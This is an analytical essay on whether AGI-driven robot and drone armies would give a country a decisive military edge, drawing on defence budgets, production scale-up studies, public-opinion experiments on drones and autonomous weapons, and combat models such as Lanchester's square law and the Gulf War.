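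Autonomy also makes deception more rewarding. A human pilot who sees something odd about a tank can ask a colleague whether it is a decoy. An autonomous weapon can use only its sensors and what it was trained to notice, and every machine with the same software may make the same mistake. An enemy who found one trick that worked could use it against the entire force until someone sent out a fix. AGI could study the failure and rewrite the software far faster than human engineers, but the machines would still have to receive the update, and the enemy would be looking for another trick.

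A harder problem is that wars produce situations nobody has seen before, so there is no data on them in advance. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), argues that today's AI methods can solve any problem for which people can measure success, given enough data and computing power. It notes that progress so far has favoured problems with clear right and wrong answers, such as mathematics. An army can easily measure whether a drone hit a vehicle, but it's much harder to measure whether the vehicle was the right one to hit, or whether the people beside it were trying to surrender.

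In the OpenAI paper, Pruet and colleagues write that, as of February 2026, either AI was not yet capable enough to change the foundations of national power or nobody had found the right way to use it. Several of the national security experts they interviewed thought adoption would be the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared an army that could not absorb AI to someone sitting before a feast with his jaw wired shut. The paper covers systems that plan and reason but deliberately leaves out the last stage of targeting, so it doesn't address whether a language model should control a weapon.

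None of these problems looks permanent. Human soldiers also fall for decoys and panic in unfamiliar situations, and AGI would by definition handle new situations about as well as a capable person. But a country couldn't find out through computer simulation alone whether its robots met that standard in combat. It would have to send them into combat or run exercises against people who tried hard to fool them.

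### American budgets and Chinese factories

The United States is trying to buy far more drones. The Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for fiscal 2027 for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which oversees uncrewed systems, up from the $225.9 million the group received the year before, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth expects hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones in 2026 and millions in later years.

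Less than a third of the money would buy uncrewed systems. Military Times reports $16.9 billion for these systems, $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones and $13.5 billion for keeping supplies moving under attack. The rest would pay for software that lets machines work together, and for institutions and staff. The Pentagon could take up to five years to spend it all.

Congress also has to approve the drone money, which was part of a $350 billion package that the administration wanted to pass separately from the regular budget (MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*). Lawmakers had not advanced that package when Senate appropriators released their own bill in November (UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027*). The Senate bill has $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone work, including an additional $3 billion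 for the autonomous warfare group.

Even a large defence budget can take a long time to turn into weapons. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes shallow stocks of munitions and the "persistent constraints of our defense industrial capacity". It also notes that almost a year after Congress passed an earlier package of defence money, the government had committed only half of it.

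China's position is harder to measure. After a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme for uncrewed combat aircraft was behind China's, according to Frenkel and colleagues. Anduril, a Californian defence start-up, then began making self-flying drones in Ohio three months ahead of schedule. TechRadar puts Chinese drone output at only about 2 million a year, mostly for civilian beginners, but that figure is a poor guide to what China could make in a war.

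China's manufacturing clusters are probably its larger advantage. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, explains that Chinese suppliers, assemblers and customers are close together, so they can improve a part much faster than their scattered Japanese competitors. One Chinese company, Unitree, has about 40 percent of the world market for four-legged robots. If another country reached AGI first and wanted to build a robot army quickly, it might have to buy parts from China, the rival it intended to overpower, or spend years learning to make them.

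### How fast could production grow?

Denain and Rivière asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand for them became nearly unlimited. They assumed that demand surged at the end of 2027 and that ordinary human managers and workers ran the expansion. Their estimates are for the whole world.

| Machine | Made in 2025 | Yearly rate by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
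| Humanoid robots | about 16,000 | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million as a central estimate |
| Drones | about 16 million | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

Production of humanoid robots has doubled every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want them for research or publicity because the robots can't yet do much useful work. If each robot lasted six months in a war, the world's entire 2025 output would keep about 8,000 in service. Production of 3 million a year would keep 1.5 million in service, a very large army if the robots could fight.

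The first delay is building factories, which takes six to nine months in China with unlimited funding and two years or more in most Western countries. American companies could convert existing car plants in six to ten months. The next constraint is the supply of precision reducers, sets of gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current world production would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if every reducer went to them. Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could raise that limit 10- to 30-fold under strong demand. Making reducers takes much less precision than making computer chips and doesn't require clean rooms.

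Drone production can grow faster, since Ukraine has shown that small workshops can make drones without purpose-built factories. But Denain and Rivière write that making a billion a year by the end of 2030 "still looks hard", mainly because of propellers. That casts doubt on Aschenbrenner's scenario of billions of drones, unless AGI could raise production much more than human managers could.

The Second World War gives some idea of how fast a determined government can expand production. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the war and 2.8-fold a year during it. But the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with wartime powers and as much money as it wanted.

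### Could robots build the robots?

Forethought's argument relies on an industrial explosion, a feedback loop in which robots build more robots. This would remove today's main limit on growth, the supply of workers. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because people have done skilled work through remotely controlled machines since the 1940s.

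He expects the robots to be cheap. If a robot costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working around the clock.

A simple example shows how fast such an economy could grow. Suppose that making one unit of output a year uses up half a unit in materials and worn-out machinery, and requires half a unit of machinery to be in place. The half unit left over is just enough to build the machinery for a second unit, so an economy that reinvested everything would double in a year. In general its yearly growth rate would be

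g = (1 − a)/b,

where a is the amount used up and b is the machinery needed, each per unit of yearly output.

Binder did a similar calculation with official American data from 2017 on what 402 industries buy from each other. If robots did all the work and the economy reinvested as much as possible, output would double roughly every year. This agrees with Forethought's estimate for physical capital. Including construction delays, he estimates a doubling time of well under two years. He assumes no new technology, so better designs could speed up growth.

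A country starting from today's economy would take much longer to reach that pace, because it would have few robots and too few machine tools to make them. Binder estimates that overall production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production might rise from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. This forecast is more optimistic than Denain and Rivière's, mainly because they left out the effect of robots building robots.

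Binder answers several objections. If some tasks prove hard to automate, he argues, people freed from all the other tasks could do them. If humans had to do one task in 20, production could still grow about 20-fold before it needed more workers. He also thinks raw materials would not stop growth, since mining is only about 1 percent of output. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that avoided fossil fuels would double closer to every two years. He thinks regulation might delay growth but probably wouldn't stop it, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than one that banned them. Forethought interviewed him about these questions and about the thermodynamic limits on physical growth.

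The calculation is persuasive about what an automated economy could do once it existed, but less so about the years before that. Shortages of particular parts matter most at the beginning, when one missing gear can hold up a whole robot, and data on an industry's average purchases won't reveal such shortages. The result also assumes that AGI can do physical work reliably, which is what today's robots do worst.

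A war would also slow the growth, because every weapon the leader makes uses output that it could have reinvested. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting only half of its output would double every 20 months. A leader that spent the other half on weapons would get its army sooner but have a smaller industrial base later. Waiting for its factories to multiply first would leave it relying on its existing forces for several years.

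An American company with a seven-month lead in AGI could use up that lead converting a single car plant to make robots. If China then reached AGI, it could build new factories in six to nine months, while the United States might still be waiting for its first new ones to open. China could therefore take the lead in robots despite reaching AGI second, unless the United States had prepared its factories in advance or found a way to stop China from using its own.

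## Would robots make war politically cheaper?

Sending robots instead of soldiers would probably make wars somewhat easier for a government to start, because soldiers' deaths and conscription do a lot to turn people against a war. But experiments with drones suggest that the effect is small for limited strikes, and most of the other drawbacks of war would remain.

### Who bears the cost?

The philosopher Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a state whose citizens had to consent to a war would rarely start one, because they would have to fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt afterwards. A monarch could declare war without giving up any luxuries, even banquets. *Immanuel Kant on War and Peace* notes that Kant wanted an elected legislature to hold the power to declare war, although he did not favour giving everyone the vote.

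Robots would directly remove only the first of those hardships, but it may be the one that matters most to voters. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military robotics might enable conflict while reducing costs* (2019) argues that autonomous weapons are changing how governments weigh the use of force for this reason. Every decision to send troops into danger hurts a government politically, and autonomous weapons might let it use force without that harm.

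Rich democracies began replacing soldiers with equipment long before anyone worried about AGI. In *Democratic Militarism*, the political scientist Jonathan Caverley argues that this makes their voters more aggressive. An army that relies on aircraft, missiles and armour loses fewer people, and the wealthy pay most of the taxes that fund it, so the average voter has less to lose by supporting a war. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning people take more risks when others bear the losses.

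To illustrate the argument, imagine a country with five voters who earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $350,000 a year. A proposed war would be worth $3,000 to each of them and cost $25,000 in total, which a 5 percent income tax would cover. It would also require a draft, and each voter thinks avoiding the risk of being drafted is worth $2,500. The middle voter would pay $2,000 in tax and bear the $2,500 risk for a $3,000 benefit, so he votes no. The other four also vote no.

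Now suppose robots make the draft unnecessary but raise the war's price to $30,000, or 6 percent of everyone's income. The middle voter pays $2,400 for something worth $3,000 to him. He and the two poorer voters vote yes, so the war goes ahead and the country spends $30,000 to gain $15,000. According to a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, Caverley's reasoning comes from a standard economic model in which the middle voter earns less than average and so favours policies that redistribute money from the rich.

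France's war in Algeria is one of Caverley's examples. Between 1955 and 1957, France increased its troops there two and a half times, from 180,000 to 450,000, but its spending rose eightfold. It exempted much of the middle class from service and kept most conscripts away from the fighting. In September 1957, 51 percent of French respondents called the war the country's most important problem, but only 9 percent called it their own family's most important problem.

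Voters may even prefer a way of fighting that works badly if it places less of a burden on them. *The Myth of Military Myopia* (Caverley, 2009) uses this preference to explain why the United States relied so heavily on firepower in Vietnam, where it was poorly suited to fighting guerrillas. The paper argues that the lighter burden mattered more to the average voter than the reduced chance of winning. Even so, more than 47,000 Americans died in combat in Vietnam, according to the conclusion of Caverley's book.

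Caverley also reports that democracies took part in 43 percent of new conflicts between 2000 and 2009, compared with less than 15 percent of new international interventions between 1960 and 1989. This fits his theory, but there were many more democracies by the 2000s, and many of them followed the United States into Afghanistan or Iraq. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much of the rise came from cheaper ways of fighting.

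### How much do casualties and conscription matter?

The standard estimate of how casualties affect public support for a war comes from John Mueller's 1973 book *War, Presidents and Public Opinion*, which compared American polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars. Support fell by about 15 percentage points each time total American casualties grew tenfold, so a rise from 100 casualties to 1,000 reduced support about as much as a rise from 10,000 to 100,000.

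If the same rule held in a war with robots, and an army used them to cut its casualties by 90 percent, its government would keep about 15 points of support that it would otherwise lose. That could rescue a president whose war divided the country evenly, but it wouldn't make an unpopular war popular. The rule doesn't cover a war with no casualties, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. It also comes from two long wars fought partly by conscripts. Total casualties rose as those wars went on, so people may have been reacting partly to the length of the war.

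In *Paying the Human Costs of War* (2009), Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler used polls and survey experiments, many about Iraq, to show that Americans tolerate casualties much better when they think a war is right and expect to win it. Expected success mattered most. If so, a robot army might gain more public support by making victory look likely than by keeping soldiers safe. But this effect could quickly reverse if the robots got stuck in a long occupation.

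In their 2011 article *Drafting Support for War*, Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky asked Americans about hypothetical wars with and without a draft. Conscription itself lowered support, and self-interest explained much of the drop, since people objected more when they or those close to them might have to serve.

The United States has had no draft since 1973, so robots would spare an American president opposition to conscription only in a war too large for volunteers to fight. That benefit would be large in a war against China that needed millions of soldiers. Robots would also help governments that already conscript, such as Ukraine's, which lowered its minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25 in 2024 despite building drones in enormous numbers.

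### What happens when people are offered a drone instead?

In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), Walsh and Schulzke tested the casualty argument on more than 3,000 Americans recruited online. Each participant read an invented news story about a planned American attack in Yemen. The attack used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and it had one of four aims: to kill terrorists, to punish a state for threatening oil shipments, to stop mass killings or to protect a government from its internal enemies. About 300 people read each of the 12 versions. The drone stories said that no American personnel would be at risk.

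People preferred drones to ground troops for all four aims, and to piloted aircraft for every aim except stopping mass killings. The differences were small. Replacing drones with ground troops lowered average support from just below "somewhat approve" part of the way towards "somewhat disapprove". This drop was about as large as the difference between men and women, and no larger than the difference between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. Support also depended on the aim of the attack, and was highest for counterterrorism. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could make the difference when the public is closely divided, but an unpopular war would probably stay unpopular.

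Even this small effect may come partly from what people infer from the choice of weapon. People who hear that the president is sending drones may assume that the target is too dangerous for troops, or that the mission will be quick. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, repeated the experiment three times but told participants that the weather had determined the choice between drones and troops. Participants then supported both equally. Walsh had helped run the original study, so this is a notable revision of his earlier finding, and it is the best reason to doubt that voters respond to the absence of risk itself.

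Europeans responded in much the same way in a 2022 experiment with 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany. Their support for an attack on terrorists averaged 3.77 out of 7 when paratroopers carried it out and 4.00 when drones did. Reminding them that drones put none of their soldiers at risk made them expect fewer military deaths but hardly changed their support. Telling them that drone strikes had often killed civilians lowered support by roughly twice as much as the use of drones had raised it.

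All these experiments concern short strikes on weak enemies, whereas AGI might supply robots that could replace infantry in a long war. The difference between losing no soldiers and losing 50,000 is far larger than any difference in casualties the participants had to consider, so the experiments could understate how much a robot army would help a government politically. Walsh and Schulzke point out that making aerial drones more autonomous wouldn't protect their pilots any better, because the pilots are already far from the battlefield. The large political benefit would have to come from robots on the ground.

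Presidents and generals make the decisions, and there is much less evidence about them. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider argued in *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions* (2017) that a president's attitude to risk affects whether unmanned weapons look attractive. They also surveyed American troops who direct air strikes from the ground, and found that many preferred piloted aircraft to drones when friendly soldiers were in danger. An officer who doesn't trust robots in an emergency may advise against a war that depends on them, regardless of public opinion.

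### Do people object to autonomous weapons?

A government that used robots to save its soldiers' lives might still lose public support by letting machines decide whom to kill. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, the United States and Germany. The survey covered six military uses of AI, some lethal and some not, under varying degrees of human control. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Respondents' unease centred on this use, and they did not reject military AI as a whole.

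People who thought AI was beneficial in general were the most supportive of its military uses, followed by people with hawkish views on foreign policy. More surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI also supported its military uses more. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may think their country needs a dangerous technology if other countries will have it.

Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults in which 48 percent opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it. Support rose to 53 percent when the question said that another country was working on them. In a contest over AGI, that would be the case from the start. But supporting a weapon's development is different from supporting a war, since someone might well want the robots for defence alone.

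Some opposition to autonomous weapons depends on how well they work. In an experiment with a large American sample, *Algorithmic Aversion?* found that attitudes depended heavily on whether people thought these weapons made more mistakes than weapons under human control. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, found that many Americans hold a moral conviction about autonomous weapons, but that some attitudes depend on results, especially the protection of civilians. AGI that made fewer errors than soldiers could therefore win over some opponents, but not those who think a machine should never make the decision to kill.

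### What have governments done with drones?

American drone campaigns are the longest record of a democracy using force at almost no risk to its own people. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 57 strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under President George W. Bush and 563 under President Barack Obama, most of them by drones. The campaign in Pakistan lasted from 2004 to 2018. It's hard to imagine an American president sending piloted aircraft into a partner country's airspace for 14 years when that country's forces might capture a crew.

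Drones therefore probably increased the amount of force the United States used, though the campaigns stayed small by the standards of war. They also replaced larger operations in some places. Obama increased drone strikes while withdrawing troops from Iraq, and the strikes let him keep attacking militants without a new occupation. American presidents had used force from a distance before, as when Bill Clinton fired cruise missiles at targets in Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998. Drones made it easier to continue such attacks for years, since they can watch a target for hours and cost little to send back the next day.

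Low risk to soldiers can also weaken legal checks on war. In 2011, American forces took part in a bombing campaign in Libya for longer than the 60 days that US law allows without approval from Congress. The Obama administration argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities" under that law, partly because it involved no American ground troops and little danger of American casualties. Future presidents could make the same argument about a much larger war if robots did the fighting.

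Wars between states offer less support for the idea of war without losses. Azerbaijan used drones to destroy much of Armenia's armour and air defence in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 and won in 44 days, but about 2,900 of its own soldiers died. Drones may have made its government more willing to fight by improving its chances of winning, rather than by sparing its soldiers.

Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, before either side had drones in large numbers, so drones don't explain why that war began. They may have helped prolong it, because each side can hold a long front with fewer soldiers than it would otherwise need, and attackers who gather in the open soon come under fire. Yet both countries have continued to lose many soldiers and to look for more. No war so far has had few deaths on both sides, or on one side fighting a strong enemy, so this part of the claim is untested.

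### Would an enemy take the threat seriously?

A government often wants to get its way by threatening war without fighting one. Sending soldiers into danger shows that it cares about the issue, because it would hardly risk their lives over something trivial. Sending robots is much weaker evidence that it cares, so a rival might conclude that the government will leave as soon as the fighting becomes expensive.

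The argument can also go the other way. Suppose a country threatens to take an island, and its rival thinks the island is worth between 0 and 10 to that country, with every value equally likely. If fighting would bring the country losses of 8 on the same scale, it will fight only if the island is worth more than 8, so there is a 20 percent chance that it means the threat. If robots cut the losses to 2, the chance rises to 80 percent. But when the robots land, the rival learns only that the island is worth more than 2. If the rival can destroy the robots, it has good reason to doubt that soldiers will follow.

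A threat to use robots would therefore be more believable, but it would reveal less about what the government would do if the robots failed. NATO had a similar problem in Kosovo in 1999. Clinton said at the start that he did not intend to send ground troops to fight, and the alliance bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat. President Slobodan Milošević may have held out longer because he expected NATO to lose patience. He gave in after it became clear that the bombing would continue, but by then Russia had also stopped backing him and NATO was discussing an invasion, so historians disagree about what persuaded him.

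In *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats*, the political scientist Amy Zegart concludes from a survey of 259 foreign military officers that costly signals are less convincing than most theories assume. She argues that drones can show resolve in other ways, for example because a country can keep using them for a very long time. Military officers are closer than the public to the people who would judge such a threat, though answering a questionnaire is different from governing a country under attack.

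Losing a robot also puts less pressure on a government to retaliate. Wargames comparing drones with crewed aircraft, and survey experiments on military officers, suggest that losing a drone provokes less escalation than losing a crew. For example, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

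This doesn't necessarily make war less likely overall. Governments may send drones to places where they would never risk a pilot, and have more confrontations as a result. If they flew four times as many risky missions and each was half as likely to start a fight, the number of fights would double.

### Would autocracies gain as much?

Kant's argument implies that robots would change little for an autocrat, who doesn't need citizens' consent. The limited evidence on Russian opinion fits this. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation completed in 2023, found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian support for a hypothetical military intervention. Moral arguments could influence that support more than any other factor tested. Russians may be reluctant to tell a pollster their views on war, so the finding is weaker evidence than the same result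 would be in a democracy.

Autocrats do worry about conscription. When Vladimir Putin ordered the mobilisation of 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country. His government has since relied mainly on volunteers, whom it attracts with large signing bonuses. It is spending money to avoid conscription, much as Caverley says democracies do, and would presumably have bought robots instead if it could.

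The Chinese public may also be easier to persuade than the public in a democracy. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran the same experiment on autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Chinese respondents were the most supportive, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, although information about the risk of hitting the wrong target changed opinions similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

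An autocrat has other reasons to want a robot army, including that soldiers can refuse orders. The RAND dissertation finds three ways autonomous weapons could encourage America's competitors to attack a third country. They could improve the chance of success and reduce the economic cost of fighting, neither of which depends on public opinion, and they could increase the political benefits of war. None of these effects is guaranteed, and each would be marginal. Democracies probably have more to gain at home from robots, but an autocracy that expects to win cheaply doesn't need a domestic reason to start a war.

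### The costs that would remain

Robots would lower some political costs a great deal and leave others as they are, or even raise them.

| Political cost | Likely effect of robots |
|---|---|
| Deaths of the country's own soldiers | Large fall, if robots also replace infantry and support troops |
| Conscription | Large fall in a major war, none where volunteers are enough |
| Taxes and debt | Could go either way, and voters may not notice borrowing |
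| Civilian deaths abroad | Remain, unless the robots make fewer mistakes than soldiers |
| Attacks on the home country | Remain, and could increase |
| Sanctions and lost allies | Remain |

The cost of war might restrain a government less than Kant hoped. Buying 4 million small drones a year at the US Army's price of about $2,900 each would cost around $12 billion. Three million humanoid robots at $30,000 each would cost $90 billion, roughly 8 percent of an American defence budget of $1.1 trillion, though robots tough enough for combat would surely cost more. The United States also paid for its wars in Iraq and Afghanistan largely by borrowing, which postponed most of the cost to taxpayers.

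Civilian deaths reduce support when people hear about them, as they did in the European experiment. But governments often survive the scandal. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted the mistake within three weeks and later decided not to punish anyone. Voters seem to care about foreign civilians, but a government would probably survive the deaths of 1,000 of them more easily than the deaths of 1,000 of its own soldiers.

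The risk of retaliation is harder to dismiss. An enemy who can no longer hurt a government by killing its soldiers has more reason to attack its cities, its power stations and the factories that build the robots. Iran answered the American drone strike that killed General Qassem Soleimani in January 2020 by firing missiles at bases in Iraq, and more than 100 American soldiers suffered brain injuries. A stronger country could strike the United States itself, in the worst case with nuclear weapons, so American voters would again face the risks of war, even as civilians.

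Other governments, too, would judge an invasion by what it did to the country invaded. In March 2022, 141 states voted at the United Nations to condemn Russia's attack on Ukraine, and many of them imposed sanctions. They would probably have been no more forgiving if Russia had sent robots. An attacker that risked none of its own people might alarm them more, since they would have less reason to expect it to stop.

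A robot army would spare the most soldiers and conscripts in a war against another great power, but that war would also put the country's own cities in the greatest danger. Against a weak country that couldn't hit back, robots would save fewer lives, but little would remain to deter voters from a war. War that meets little opposition at home is most plausible against a weak country, and a government doesn't need a decisive advantage to fight such a war.

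## Would a robot army defeat a capable opponent?

The leader's robot army would probably win a non-nuclear war quickly against a rival with a good army but older technology, if the rival made serious mistakes. Better machines would help much less against a skilled army in well-prepared positions, and the war could become a contest over who could replace losses for longer. If the leader won, it would still have to govern the country it had beaten.

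### The Gulf War of 1991

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the American-led coalition's quick victory in the Gulf War. In Situational Awareness, he attributes the victory to guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. None of this was "godlike", he writes, so superintelligence wouldn't have to produce miraculous technology to have the same effect.

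In *Victory Misunderstood*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle (1996) agrees that technology mattered, but argues that it led to a rout only because Iraqi units made mistakes that left them vulnerable to it. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the six weeks of bombing before the ground war, and the best Iraqi units fought back. US Marines attacked mostly in 1960s tanks without thermal sights, which detect heat, yet lost fewer tanks than the Army did with its newest model. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, a highly skilled practice enemy with simulated T-72s, the tank Iraq's best units used, almost always beat American units that had the new tanks.

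Biddle's main example is the Battle of 73 Easting, which took place in a sandstorm on 26 February. Three American cavalry units attacked a larger brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force. They destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one of their own to Iraqi fire. The loose sand that the Iraqis had piled around their vehicles gave away their positions on the flat desert and could not stop a tank shell. Iraqi lookouts sent no warning, and many crews apparently mistook the first explosions for an air raid and ran to their shelters.

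Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army reconstructed the battle in a computer simulation, then ran it again under different conditions.

| Simulated battle | American vehicles lost, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and get a warning | Almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning but stay behind piles of sand | About 2 |
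| Iraqis make both mistakes, Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
| Iraqis make both mistakes, Americans have neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| Iraqis make both mistakes, Americans arrive in a straggling line | More than 25 |

When the simulated Iraqis corrected both mistakes, their losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. They waited below ground level, where thermal sights couldn't detect them, and came up to fire only when the Americans were close enough to see.

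The simulation also gives Aschenbrenner some support, because correcting only one of the mistakes barely helped the Iraqis. Biddle concludes that the more advanced an attacker's weapons are, the closer to perfect a defence has to be, and no real army is perfect. AGI could also supply much of the skill that Biddle treats as separate from technology, by giving every robot the tactics of the best crew. But a rival could use its own AI to look for mistakes in its defences before the leading country found them. Even AI that was six months out of date might well be good enough to check whether tanks were visible.

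Biddle finds that the coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the region, whereas Aschenbrenner writes that it barely matched them. This barely weakens Aschenbrenner's case, because numbers were about even or favoured Iraq in several of the battles the coalition won most easily.

### How much is quality worth against numbers?

The leader's army might be better than its opponent's, larger, or both. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a way to compare these advantages. Suppose the leader has A robots and the rival has B, and that they can all see and shoot at each other. If each of the leader's robots destroys a enemies an hour and each of the rival's destroys b, the two forces shrink at these rates:

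dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays the same throughout the fight, so the leader wins if aA² is larger than bB². A force's fighting strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its size, hence the name "square law". Size matters this much because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

A force half the size of its opponent needs four times the quality per machine to match it, and a force a tenth of the size needs 100 times the quality. The law predicts a rout when one side is ahead in both numbers and quality. A leader with twice as many robots, each twice as good, has eight times the strength of its rival. The leader would destroy the rival's entire force and lose about 6 percent of its own.

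*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND Corporation report (Burdette et al., 2026), suggests that the US military use AI in ways that rely on mass and deception. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* illustrates the case for mass with a battle between 300 fighter aircraft and 950 cheap drones, where each fighter is nine times as good as a drone. Under Lanchester's law, the fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones have 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

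Whether such a swarm is worth buying depends on its price. The RAND team estimates that a J-20, a crewed Chinese stealth fighter, costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. The same budget would buy 4.7 times as many robotic fighters, so the J-20 would have to be about 22 times as good to be the better purchase. According to ScienceBlog, the team thinks that nine to one is probably the largest advantage in quality that a country can expect against a sophisticated enemy. That limit comes from comparing German and American fighters in 1945, and superintelligence might exceed it. If the limit held, a rival with more factories could cancel even a nine-to-one advantage in quality by building three times as many drones as the leader.

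Real battles often violate the law's assumptions. If gunners fire blindly into an area, a larger enemy force gives them more to hit, which cancels part of the benefit of numbers. Strength is then quality times number, without the square, so a force half the size needs only twice the quality to match its enemy. Much the same happens in narrow streets, where only a few machines can fight at once. A one-way drone also behaves more like ammunition than like a soldier, because it can attack only once. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) therefore also uses equations originally developed for warships firing salvos of missiles to explain the effect of cheap drones in Ukraine. The Dupuy Institute, which studies past battles, warns that all such models rest on a "base of sand", because researchers know so little about how real combat works.

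A machine's effectiveness also depends on what the enemy does. Fitting the law to the simulated Battle of 73 Easting, using 68 American vehicles and the 86 Iraqi vehicles they destroyed, makes each American vehicle about 28 times as effective as an Iraqi one. When the Iraqis correct both mistakes in the simulation, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 1, although neither side's vehicles have changed.

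### What happens when both sides have more drones?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked whether attackers or defenders gain when both sides enlarge their forces. In their model of an invasion, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly over N points along a front. The attacker concentrates on a few of them, but it can fit at most M units at any one point before they get in each other's way. It also needs B times as many units as the defender at a point to break through. A military rule of thumb puts B at three. If both sides have just enough units to fill n points, the number that break through is

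S = nM(1 − Bn/N),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table uses 10 points, room for 1,000 drones at each, and a two-to-one requirement.

| Drones on each side | Drones that break through |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 800 |
| 5,000 or more | 0 |

Growing drone forces help the attacker at first, because a small defending force leaves weak points everywhere, but they help the defender once it has enough drones to hold every point.

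Garfinkel and Dafoe are less sure that this applies to a drone swarm attacking a single target, such as an aircraft carrier. Larger swarms would probably favour the attacker at first by exhausting the ship's defences. Defenders might later have enough drones to fill the surrounding air, but Garfinkel and Dafoe call that shift "plausible but far from certain". They expect no such shift in missile defence, because interceptors sometimes miss and too many would interfere with one another.

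Their model has both sides growing together, whereas the leader would be trying to outgrow its rival. That might not help in the model, because once the defender has 5,000 drones, the attacker can't fit enough drones at any point to break through, even with a million in reserve. Better drones would help more. If the leader's drones could break through at equal numbers, the defender would need 10,000 drones to be safe. If they could break through while outnumbered, no number would be enough, because crowding limits the defender too. However, the model covers only one round of fighting, and an attacker with a million drones could send them in waves.

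The same reasoning applies to hacking, which might disable a rival's weapons before any robots fought. Suppose the rival's software has 10 unknown flaws, the leader and the rival each find some at random, and the rival repairs the ones it finds. If both find nine, the leader can expect to have 0.9 flaws left to exploit. If the leader's AGI finds nine and the rival finds only three, the leader can expect to have 6.3. Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that a country can keep its critical systems off every network, and that AGI would have no reliable way around this. But Stuxnet, an American and Israeli cyberweapon, got into isolated computers at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, probably on a USB stick.

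These results depend on a few assumptions about how attackers and defenders behave, and hard evidence is scarce. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues complain in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* that most scholars have assumed, without testing the idea, that new technologies favour attackers.

### Why have drones not produced quick victories in Ukraine?

Both armies in Ukraine have millions of drones, and both have struggled to advance. In June 2023 Ukraine sent newly trained brigades with Western tanks against Russian minefields and trenches in the south. They advanced less than 20 kilometres in five months. Russia captured roughly 4,000 square kilometres in 2024, which is less than 1 percent of Ukraine.

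Weisiger explains that any weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target. As drones became more important, both armies invested in jammers and hung nets. Troops also have to spread out and hide, which makes it hard to exploit a gap in the enemy's line. No weapon reliably survives for long under so much fire, so an AGI-led army would depend on how fast its factories could replace its losses.

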